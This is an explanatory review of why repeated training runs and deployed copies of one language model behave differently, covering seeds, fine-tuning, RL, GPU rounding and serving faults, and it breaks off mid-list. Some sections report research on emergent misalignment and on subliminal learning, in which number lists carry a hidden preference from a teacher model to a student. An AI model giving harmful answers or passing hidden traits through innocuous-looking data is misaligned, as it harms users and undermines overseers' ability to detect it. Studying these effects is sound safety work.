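In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if the match was close. For Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights, only 30 percent of the features were shared. For a model with 160 million weights, 42 percent were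 shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on that smaller model, about 35 percent of the features still appeared in only one.

Some of the features without a counterpart were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the other had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful description of a model's insides, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

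This makes it hard to compare two language models using autoencoders. If a researcher trained one autoencoder on each of two language models pretrained from different seeds and found that 30 percent of the features matched, the language models might still be identical inside, because two autoencoders trained on the same language model can give the same figure. The match can also be misleadingly high. Another group had found that features matched well between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in that collection had started from the same seed, which had probably contributed to the match.

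The share of common features also depends on the autoencoder. It falls as autoencoders get larger and rises as they are trained longer, and earlier studies with an older design found that over 90 percent of features matched on GPT-2. A researcher who wants to compare two language models therefore first needs to train the autoencoder several times on one of them, to see how many features the runs share.

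## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning repeated from one starting model

Developers rarely pretrain the same language model twice, but they often repeat the later stages of training. They take one pretrained model, often released by another organisation, and train it further. In fine-tuning, the model learns from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. Because pretrained networks are usually less sensitive to small changes than new ones, models trained from the same starting point tend to reach nearly the same score on the task they were trained on. Their behaviour outside that task is less predictable.

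### One BERT, fine-tuned a hundred times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting weights of a small output layer on top of BERT. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

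The researchers then tried sentences that expose a shortcut. When one sentence follows from another, the two often share many words, so a model can do well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. The shortcut fails on this pair:

- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

The second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent and averaged 19 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is underspecification in a language task, because the training data fit more than one rule and chance determined which one each model learned.

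Other faults appeared in every run. None of the 100 models got more than 4 percent right on sentence pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

On the standard test, pairs of models agreed on 93.1 percent of the questions on average. Jordan's image classifiers disagreed about as often as they were wrong, which here would mean disagreement on about 16 percent of questions instead of 7. The rule fails here because it depends on unanimous answers nearly always being right, and all 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong. The test's own answer is arguably wrong for some of those questions. The shared starting model may also have led the runs to make the same mistakes.

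The models that relied on shared words and those that used grammar had reached separate solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), dividing the 100 models by their scores on the shared-word sentences gives almost the same two groups as dividing them by the loss barriers between them. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier, starting from the same model led the runs to similar solutions, but it didn't do so for these language models.

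Developers can easily mistake this variation for progress. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes as if each would give the same score every time. It then repeated one recipe with only the seed changed, and the scores varied roughly twice as much as the usual margin of error would suggest. That margin accounts for the limited number of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

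### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

The average result over many seeds can be one that no individual model produces. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* with Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Because they couldn't afford to pretrain a large model many times, they took a pretrained one, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions.

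When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the models with half a billion weights scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at or above the 25 percent that guessing would give. At more than 20 percent, all 80 models scored around 25 percent or higher.

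If p is the share of runs that succeed, the average score is

average = p × (average of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (average of failed runs)

Suppose 48 of 80 runs score 30 percent and the other 32 score zero. The average is 18 percent, although no model scores near that. If a change to the data increases the number of runs that score 30 percent to 64, the average rises to 24 percent, even though the successful runs score no higher than before. A developer who trains only one model sees its score but can't tell how likely that result was.

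A larger model may make success more likely. With the same 10 percent mixture, the models with 1.5 billion weights all scored around or above the guessing level. But when small models were trained from scratch to turn statements into questions, scores varied more among the larger ones. From "The dog that is barking is hungry", a model that moves the main verb produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while one that moves the first "is" produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?". The training questions fitted both rules. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

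Overall training loss gave no sign of such groups. In the 80 runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, it formed a single smooth cluster.

Repeated runs can also differ in when an ability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the PolyPythias, which are repeated runs of the Pythia models. One task was to continue a repeated pattern of numbers. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, at different points in training, but some models smaller than these never did. In each case the ability appeared abruptly, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying the learned attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump gave it much of the ability early.

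### When a model's answers become its training data

Two fine-tuning runs learn from the same examples, perhaps in a different order, so the data keep pulling them towards the same answers. In reinforcement learning, each run produces its own examples. GRPO, a widely used method for language models, has the model answer each question several times and scores the answers. It then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

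Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two right answers have an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones −1.

Suppose a model uses algebra for half its answers and a diagram for the other half, and both methods work equally well. In one run, the model gives four answers, and by chance the two right ones use algebra and the two wrong ones use diagrams. Training then makes the model use algebra more often. In another run, chance may lead it to use diagrams more often instead. Once the model seldom uses a method, it has few chances to be rewarded for it, so it may never return to that method.

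The reward limits this drift wherever it favours one answer, and many developers also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. Repeated runs will therefore probably agree on what the reward measures and differ more in what it does not measure, such as length, method or tone.

Reinforcement learning had a reputation for unreliable results before developers applied it to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a program ten times to make a simulated animal run, using the same settings but different random seeds. They split the results into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed enough that a reader could have mistaken them for results from two different algorithms.

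Language models trained from a good pretrained model have given much steadier scores. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 percent on six sets of mathematics problems, although on one set they ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports a standard deviation of less than half a point across three seeds, again averaged over six sets. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three runs, all started from the same weights, that trained a model to find the right spot on a computer screen. The scores on each test differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, even though the seed also determined which 8,000 training prompts each run used.

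The starting model probably explains much of this steadiness. *WinDOM* also applied GRPO directly to a small pretrained model, without the preparatory fine-tuning. Most of that model's early answers were in the wrong format, and it never scored above 30 percent on the main test. Three seeds are also too few to reveal an outcome that occurs in, say, one run in twenty.

Behaviour that the reward doesn't constrain varied more, as expected. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-weight model averaged 68.7 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their answers averaged 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076. Relative to their averages, length varied about sixteen times as much as accuracy. A customer who pays by the token would notice the difference in length sooner than the difference in accuracy.

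The ranking of the runs can also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives these GRPO results on problems from an American mathematics competition:

| Seed | Problems solved in one attempt | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

The run with seed 42 did worst with one attempt and best with 256. It may have kept a wider variety of methods, which lowers accuracy on a single attempt but helps over many. With only three runs, the reversal could also be chance.

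### Personality, politics and misbehaviour

Changing the seed is likely to affect a chatbot's personality, because many tones of voice can earn the same reward. Online discussions quote an OpenAI employee known as roon as saying on X that if developers keep the data and change only the reinforcement-learning seed, "you would have a slightly different personality". In the same remark, roon calls training a random walk and says that OpenAI tries to limit personality drift because people grow attached to its models. Roon is in a position to know, but the remark circulates in shortened form and includes no measurements, so readers can't tell whether users would notice a "slightly different" personality or only the developers would.

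*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models by five methods each, on examples mixed in eleven proportions, and scored how far the resulting models agreed with Democratic positions. It repeated every combination with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the method. If the score runs from 0 to 1, as its comparison with the mixing proportions implies, agreement was nearly the same across seeds for some combinations and varied by several points out of a hundred for others.

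Direct preference optimisation, which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, generally made the models less sensitive to the random seed. This fits the idea that training on the same examples keeps runs similar. But the effect of preference optimisation on later GRPO training was mixed.

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying change in behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". If this happened only with certain random seeds, a developer could retrain with a different seed and might avoid the problem.

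In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned one model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, each time varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They hoped to find a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better in general. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked more test questions, and no run was clearly better. This suggests that the misalignment comes from the data and not from luck, although the researchers varied the training schedule and not the seed alone.

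In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 sets of data. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Those models differed in more than their seeds, so it remains uncertain whether two models trained from one recipe with different seeds would also develop different faults.

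### A preference hidden in numbers

Two models can give similar answers and still respond differently to further training. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a striking example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. A common version of the experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, goes like this:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats.
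2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often outputs "cat", although it was fine-tuned only on numbers. In one version with wolves, Nief and colleagues raised the share of replies mentioning a wolf from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference generally didn't pass between models with different starting weights.

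*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) isolates the effect of starting weights in small classifiers. A student network learns only from its teacher's extra outputs, which have nothing to do with the classification task. A student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16 percent accuracy on the task, while one with different starting weights reached 9.52 percent, close to the 8.37 percent of a network that had learned nothing from the teacher.

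### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change d turns the starting model into the teacher. Let J describe how the number outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, and one training step of size η that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

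s = η × JᵀJd

Multiplying the matching entries of s and d and adding the products shows whether s points the same way as d. The sum is η × |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's overall change, whatever the outputs are about.

Suppose a model has two weights, its number output is w₁ + w₂, and its liking for owls is w₁. The teacher's training raised w₁ by 2 and w₂ by 1, so its number output is 3 higher. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student raises both weights by 0.3. Its liking for owls grows, although it trained only on the number output. A student with a different start might produce numbers from w₂ − w₁. Raising that output would lower w₁, so its liking for owls could fall.

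*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a first step near the shared start, and later steps can go in other directions. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports a handwritten-digit experiment in which about 78 percent of all steps pointed slightly towards learning the digits. The students' final accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 percent between runs, so the amount that passes from teacher to student depends heavily on chance.

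The proof also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the cat-loving teacher has only received an instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Undoing this change in the student removed more than half of the acquired preference. A different model represents cats by a different vector, so training it on the same generated numbers may not make it like cats.

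That explanation is probably incomplete. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students also acquired a skill, counting letters, from unrelated data. Their accuracy rose from 27.3 percent to as much as 59.8 percent, while the best steering vector reached only 48.8 percent.

### Must teacher and student share a start?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with Pythia models that shared some parts of their pretraining but not others. They had to train two of the models themselves because existing models labeled as having different starting weights turned out to have the same ones. For each pairing, they ran many versions of the number experiment, with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. They then counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

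| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise in preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Models pass on preferences through number lists most strongly when they are copies of one pretrained model. Sharing only the starting weights preserved a small part of the effect, perhaps because pretraining changes how a model's weights connect numbers with animals. Some transfer occurred even when the models shared neither starting weights nor training text, and in one such case the preference rose by 61 points. In a second family of models, sharing starting weights gave no advantage over sharing training text.

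The teaching method also matters. When the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage over different models. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, so the preference is less hidden than in a list of numbers.

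Researchers still disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when the addition was moderate in size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they changed the opening instruction between training and testing, for instance from "You are Qwen" to "You are ChatGPT". Tang and colleagues got transfer while training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability with language.

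Transfer can also work in only one direction. In the bear experiments, the Pythia model with 160 million weights passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them. Preference transfer is therefore an unreliable test of whether two models began as the same model.

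## Tests that run one set of weights many times

Two copies of one model's weights can give different answers for two reasons. At temperatures above zero, the model deliberately samples tokens at random. The same calculation can also accidentally round differently from one run to the next. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, call these intentional and implementation randomness. Researchers measure implementation randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the intentional kind.

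### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines ran a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match at most 8 percent of the time.

All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, which stop just before Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are right, since Queens is part of New York City. This split accounts for only two different texts, so most of the 80 must have diverged later. Thinking Machines then rewrote some of the kernels, the low-level routines that each carry out one operation on the processor, and repeated the test, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

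### Why the usual explanation is incomplete

A GPU's many cores work at the same time and finish in an unpredictable order, but according to Thinking Machines, this normally doesn't affect the results of the kernels a language model needs to produce text. There are usually enough separate sums to give each core a whole one, and when several cores share a sum, the program combines their partial results in a fixed order. That is why a GPU could repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times without a single digit changing. Programmers often blame the order in which cores finish for differences between runs. It does cause them in some other kernels, which add up the cores' results as they arrive, so the rounding varies.

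The batch size does change. On a busy server, each core can take one request's sum and add it up from beginning to end. When only a few requests come in, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores. Each method gives exactly the same result when repeated on the same numbers, but the two methods add the numbers in different orders.

To show this, Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in a calculation that added products as large as a million. Each version gave the same result every time it was run. An engineer who replays the whole batch will therefore get the same output, but a customer who repeats one question may not. The problem affects ordinary processors as well as GPUs.

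### From a rounding difference to a different recipe

Joshi and colleagues imagine a model continuing the words "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", with "eggs" and "butter" almost equally likely to come next. Suppose the score for "eggs" is the sum of 24.4 and seven copies of 0.04, the score for "butter" is 24.5, and the computer keeps only three digits.

| | Busy server: one core adds all eight numbers | Quiet server: two cores add four numbers each |
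|---|---|---|
| Partial sums | None | 24.4 and 0.16 |
| Score for "eggs" | 24.4 | 24.6 |
| Score for "butter" | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Next word at temperature zero | "butter" | "eggs" |

The single core starts from 24.4 and loses each 0.04 it adds to rounding. On the quiet server, the second core first adds four small numbers together, and their total is large enough not to be rounded away. The two servers' recipes differ from that word on.

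*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model with 8 billion weights was answering an exam question. At step 280, one token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5. This reversed the order of the two leading tokens, and the texts differed from there on. The model used a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits and has no value between 24.5 and 24.625, so this was the smallest change in the score that the computer could store.

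In that case, the researchers had sent the request alone, so the batch did not cause the variation. They traced it to the default attention routine in cuDNN, a library from the chip maker NVIDIA, running on an H100 GPU. They ran the same request through three versions of their serving software, three or four times each, and every version produced at least two different texts. After they switched off that routine and a reduced-precision setting, all the repeats matched. They don't know which step inside the routine caused the variation. The claim that all of a language model's kernels repeat exactly for a fixed batch is therefore too broad, although it seems to hold for most of them.

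In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how far such differences spread. They recorded a model's answers to 350 requests processed one at a time, then sent the same requests again at six per second so that the server batched them. The first few hundred tokens often matched, and some answers matched for all 512. But after the first differing token, most answers matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

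### Which tokens are at risk

A rounding error matters most where the model is undecided. If a token has probability p and its score changes by a small amount δ, its probability changes by about

p × (1 − p) × δ

Raising the score by 0.125, the size of the change in the exam question, lifts a probability of 50 percent to 53.1 percent, but a probability of 99 percent only to 99.1 percent.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in real models. They put ten exam questions into batches with other, randomly chosen questions, ran each set-up 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at every step. They compared runs only up to the first point where one chose a different token, so the preceding text was always the same. The scores varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably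 only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The four main models came from different companies and had 8 to 12 billion weights. Results were similar on three NVIDIA processors and one from Huawei. Versions of Google's Gemma with 270 million to 12 billion weights varied by about the same amount, so a larger model is not necessarily steadier. Larger batches increased the variation. Each test ran on a single processor, and all used the same 16-bit number format. The researchers expect that spreading a model over several processors could add more differences.

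Most tokens are unlikely to change between runs, because a model is usually nearly certain of the next one, for instance when it is halfway through a word. But a long answer contains many tokens that could change. If each token had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of coming out differently, a 500-token answer would stay the same only 61 percent of the time. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate the risk from one run, instead of many, by looking for tokens with middling probabilities.

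The same shifts affect randomly sampled text. If the probability of "eggs" rises from 50 to 53.1 percent, a random number between those two values now picks "eggs" instead of "butter". That happens in about three draws out of 100, so a fixed sampling seed doesn't guarantee the same text. Without a fixed seed, the shifts would be hard to notice because the random draws cause far more variation.

### How often whole answers match

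Qi and colleagues tested 1,316 set-ups, each a combination of GPU, model, question and batch size. For each, they ran the same question ten times at temperature zero with different companion requests, let the model write 500 tokens, and compared the full text of all 45 possible pairs of answers. With ordinary batching, 52.59 percent of the pairs were identical. That average is about what you would get if the ten answers fell into one group of seven identical answers and another of three, where 24 of the 45 pairs, or 53 percent, would match.

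Within each set-up, the batch size stayed the same and only the other requests in the batch changed. But ordinary batching pads every request to the length of the longest one, so a longer request changes the shape of the calculation for the whole batch. Agreement ranged from 40 to 63 percent, depending on the model and the GPU. With one small model divided between two GPUs, all pairs matched for single requests, but only 22 percent did in batches of eight.

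Two runs can produce the same text even when their arithmetic differs. Only 36 percent of the pairs had identical scores for the 20 highest-scoring tokens at every step. In about another 17 percent, the scores differed but the text was the same.

Many of these differences matter little to a reader. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which final answers, such as the chosen option in a multiple-choice test, were often much more stable than the wording around them. But they also cite repeated runs at temperature zero in which accuracy on a task varied by more than ten percent. A model's actions can also change. In a separate check of 188 requests that asked a model to call a software function, Qi and colleagues found two in which the batch changed the call. For an AI agent that books flights, one changed call in 94 would matter more than a change in how it words Feynman's birthplace.

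### Image generators with a fixed seed

People who generate images often save the seed to get the same picture again. Many image generators start from random noise, which the seed fixes, and remove it step by step. The seed doesn't fix the order in which the computer adds numbers during those steps. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image generators by making each picture once alone and once in a batch, with everything else unchanged. Repeating either procedure exactly gave the same picture in every pixel, but the pictures made alone and in a batch differed in nearly every case.

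The researchers scored the resemblance between the two versions on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the averages for tests with 100 prompts:

| Image generator | Number format | Average similarity, batched and alone |
|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | 16-bit | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 16-bit | 0.999 |
| SDXL | 16-bit | 0.876 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 16-bit | 0.875 |
| HiDream-O1 | 8-bit floating point | 0.686 |
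| Emu3.5 | 16-bit | 0.598 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, with sampling | 16-bit | 0.400 |

HiDream-O1 was the one exception. The pictures it made in batches were identical to those it made one at a time in the 16-bit format and with 8-bit whole numbers, but every picture changed in 8-bit floating point. So the number format can determine whether one set of weights gives repeatable results.

Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro had the lowest scores. Both build a picture one token at a time, as a language model builds a text, so one switched token probably changes everything after it. Most of the altered pictures were as good as the originals, but pictures containing digits sometimes got worse. In one case, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it ran the prompt alone but corrupted the digits when it ran the prompt in a batch. Changing the type of GPU altered Janus-Pro's pictures about as much as batching did.

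### Kernels that ignore the batch

*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if, on the same hardware and software, an input always gives the same output, bit for bit, regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it, or the input's position among them.

To achieve it, Thinking Machines changed the three operations that add up long lists of numbers. Attention, which draws on all the earlier tokens, was the hardest. An ordinary kernel divides those tokens according to how many cores are free, so it might cut 1,000 tokens into four blocks of 250 one time and two blocks of 500 the next. The rewritten kernel always uses a fixed block size, for example three blocks of 256 and a final block of 232 for the remainder. The server can still spread the blocks over several cores, but the boundaries no longer depend on how busy the server is.

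Other developers soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, a program for serving language models. vLLM, another such program, also has a version.

Repeatable arithmetic can help with reinforcement learning as well as debugging. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. Both programs hold the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. When Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems with this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through unless the training method corrected for it. Once the two programs' results matched bit for bit, training ran smoothly without any correction.

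New kernels can easily break batch invariance again. Programmers increasingly have AI agents write kernels, and they usually test them for speed and for agreement within a tolerance. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batching matters and found that 19 gave batch-dependent results. When they added a bitwise check to the agents' own testing, the share of new kernels that passed rose from 68 to 92 percent, and the kernels kept most of their speed.

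### Checking afterwards, or fixing the shape

With batch-invariant kernels, every request in a batch takes the slower route, even if only one customer needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 so that only those who ask for repeatability pay for it. For their requests, it works like this:

1. The server generates tokens in the ordinary, fast way, in whatever batch is convenient.
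2. After a few dozen tokens, it computes them again in a calculation whose shape never varies, so the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the two results match, it releases the tokens to the user.
4. If they don't, it discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there.

The check takes much less time than the original generation, because a model can process many known tokens at once but has to produce new ones one by one. More than half of the requests never needed a correction. Checking more tokens at a time is more efficient but wastes more work when one of them is wrong, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

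Qi and colleagues do not change the kernels but fix the shape of the batch. In the main version of BlockLock, each request gets a row whose width is a multiple of, say, 64 tokens. A prompt of 150 tokens is padded at the front to 192 and keeps that width regardless of the other requests in the batch. The number of rows is also fixed. In all the set-ups they tested, including those on two GPUs, the protected request produced the same text every time.

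That guarantee is narrower than batch invariance. It no longer holds if the operator changes the number of rows, and it requires kernels whose results repeat exactly for a given shape, so the researchers had to exclude the unstable cuDNN routine. Neither method guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU.

### What repeatability costs

Published slowdown figures are hard to compare because some measure extra time and others measure lost speed. A server that produces half as many tokens per second has lost 50 percent of its speed but takes 100 percent longer to produce the same output. The table converts all the figures to extra time.

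| Method | Extra time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels in vLLM | 61.5% (42 seconds instead of 26) | Ordinary vLLM, 1,000 short answers on one GPU |
| SGLang's repeatable mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | 124% (415 tokens per second instead of 931) | Ordinary SGLang with 11 requests |
| vLLM's own batch-invariant mode, measured by Qi and colleagues | 118 to 150% | Ordinary vLLM in batches of four |
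| BlockLock in vLLM | 5.4 to 6.9% | Ordinary vLLM in batches of four |
| BlockLock in PyTorch | 0.5 to 0.8% | Ordinary padded batches in PyTorch |

The 61.5 percent slowdown was measured after some improvement. Thinking Machines' first version, which the company had not put much effort into optimising, took 55 seconds, more than twice as long as ordinary vLLM. In the SGLang test, all 11 requests slowed down, although only one needed repeatable output.

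The lowest figure in the table is the least impressive, because PyTorch without special serving software is slow to begin with. On one set of exam questions, BlockLock added a smaller percentage to the running time in PyTorch than in vLLM, but it still took 1,201 milliseconds in PyTorch and 903 in vLLM.

Gond and colleagues and Qi and colleagues were each measuring rivals to their own methods, so they had reason to choose conditions that suited their own. BlockLock wastes work on padding when the requests in a batch differ greatly in length, and it added 43.5 percent to the time in a test based on real code-editing requests. Thinking Machines reported that its matrix-multiplication kernel lost about 20 percent of its speed, whereas Gond and colleagues measured a peak speed 63 percent lower, with matrices from a different model. The slowdown evidently depends on the matrix shapes and the hardware.

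### Does repeatability hide what a model might do?

Thinking Machines treats accidental variation as a bug that engineers should fix. Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, claiming in their subtitle that deterministic inference "kills". They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a question, and that a test that looks at only one of them hides the rest.

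This matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to some question one time in 100. A tester who works at temperature zero will see the most likely reply each time and conclude that the model is safe. With 100 random samples, the tester would have a 63 percent chance of seeing the dangerous reply at least once. Joshi and colleagues report that tests with a single fixed answer underestimated such risks, and that models did worse at reasoning when they could no longer try several approaches and vote on the result. They would prefer developers to aim for stable probabilities and stable meaning rather than identical bits.

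The argument is convincing against testing only at temperature zero, but arithmetic can be repeatable at other temperatures too. CoRun, another serving method that Qi and colleagues describe, gives each request its own random-number generator, so the draws don't depend on the request's place in the batch. A tester could collect 100 different answers with 100 seeds and, if the 57th is dangerous, replay it exactly to find out what went wrong. Qi and colleagues say the same technique would work with BlockLock, although they tested BlockLock only at temperature zero.

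Accidental variation is also a poor way to discover the range of a model's answers. At temperature zero, it changes the answer only when the top options are nearly tied. If "yes" has a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent, a rounding error will practically never change the answer to "no", however many times the test is run. Random sampling would produce "no" about three times in ten.

Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit identical output is valuable for debugging, for checking software after an update and for some scientific audits, so the disagreement is mainly about what a server should do by default. Gond and colleagues expect only certain tasks to need repeatable output and consider variety useful in creative work, which is why LLM-42 makes repeatable output optional for each request.

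## Observations of deployed copies of one model

Researchers who run one set of weights many times can choose the processor, the kernels and the batch, but a paying customer can choose little more than the model's name. The same name can refer to several different systems.

### What surrounds the weights

When a customer sends a question, a router picks a server. The server adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of any tools the model may use and, in some products, notes saved from the customer's earlier conversations. A chat template joins this into one text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The model then processes the text on a particular kind of processor, in a particular number format, using instructions compiled for that processor. Sampling code picks the tokens, and filters may block the answer.

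A change in any of these can alter the answer even if the weights stay the same. For example, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* covers tool calls by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It advises people who run the model to use a version with a chat template newer than a certain update.

Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory and time, which is called quantisation. Whether a rounded copy counts as the same model is a borderline case, because its weights are strictly different but it may carry the same name.

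### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers worse in August and September 2025. One was in the routing, and the other two affected only TPU servers.

| | Wrong server | Stray characters | Lost tokens |
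|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The router sent short requests to servers set up for very long texts | A wrong setting on TPU servers | A compiler bug on TPU servers |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Main fix | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
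| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |

The routing fault affected few requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and two days later the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 16 percent. The share was far lower for customers who used the same model through other companies, peaking at 0.18 percent on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

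About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 2 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 20 would have a 33 percent chance of at least one error. The actual errors were not independent, because Anthropic's router tends to keep a conversation on the same kind of server. As a result, some customers got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

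The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the text. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and programs might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault had a longer history:

1. Anthropic's models compute the probabilities of the next token in a 16-bit format. To save time, the TPU compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits.
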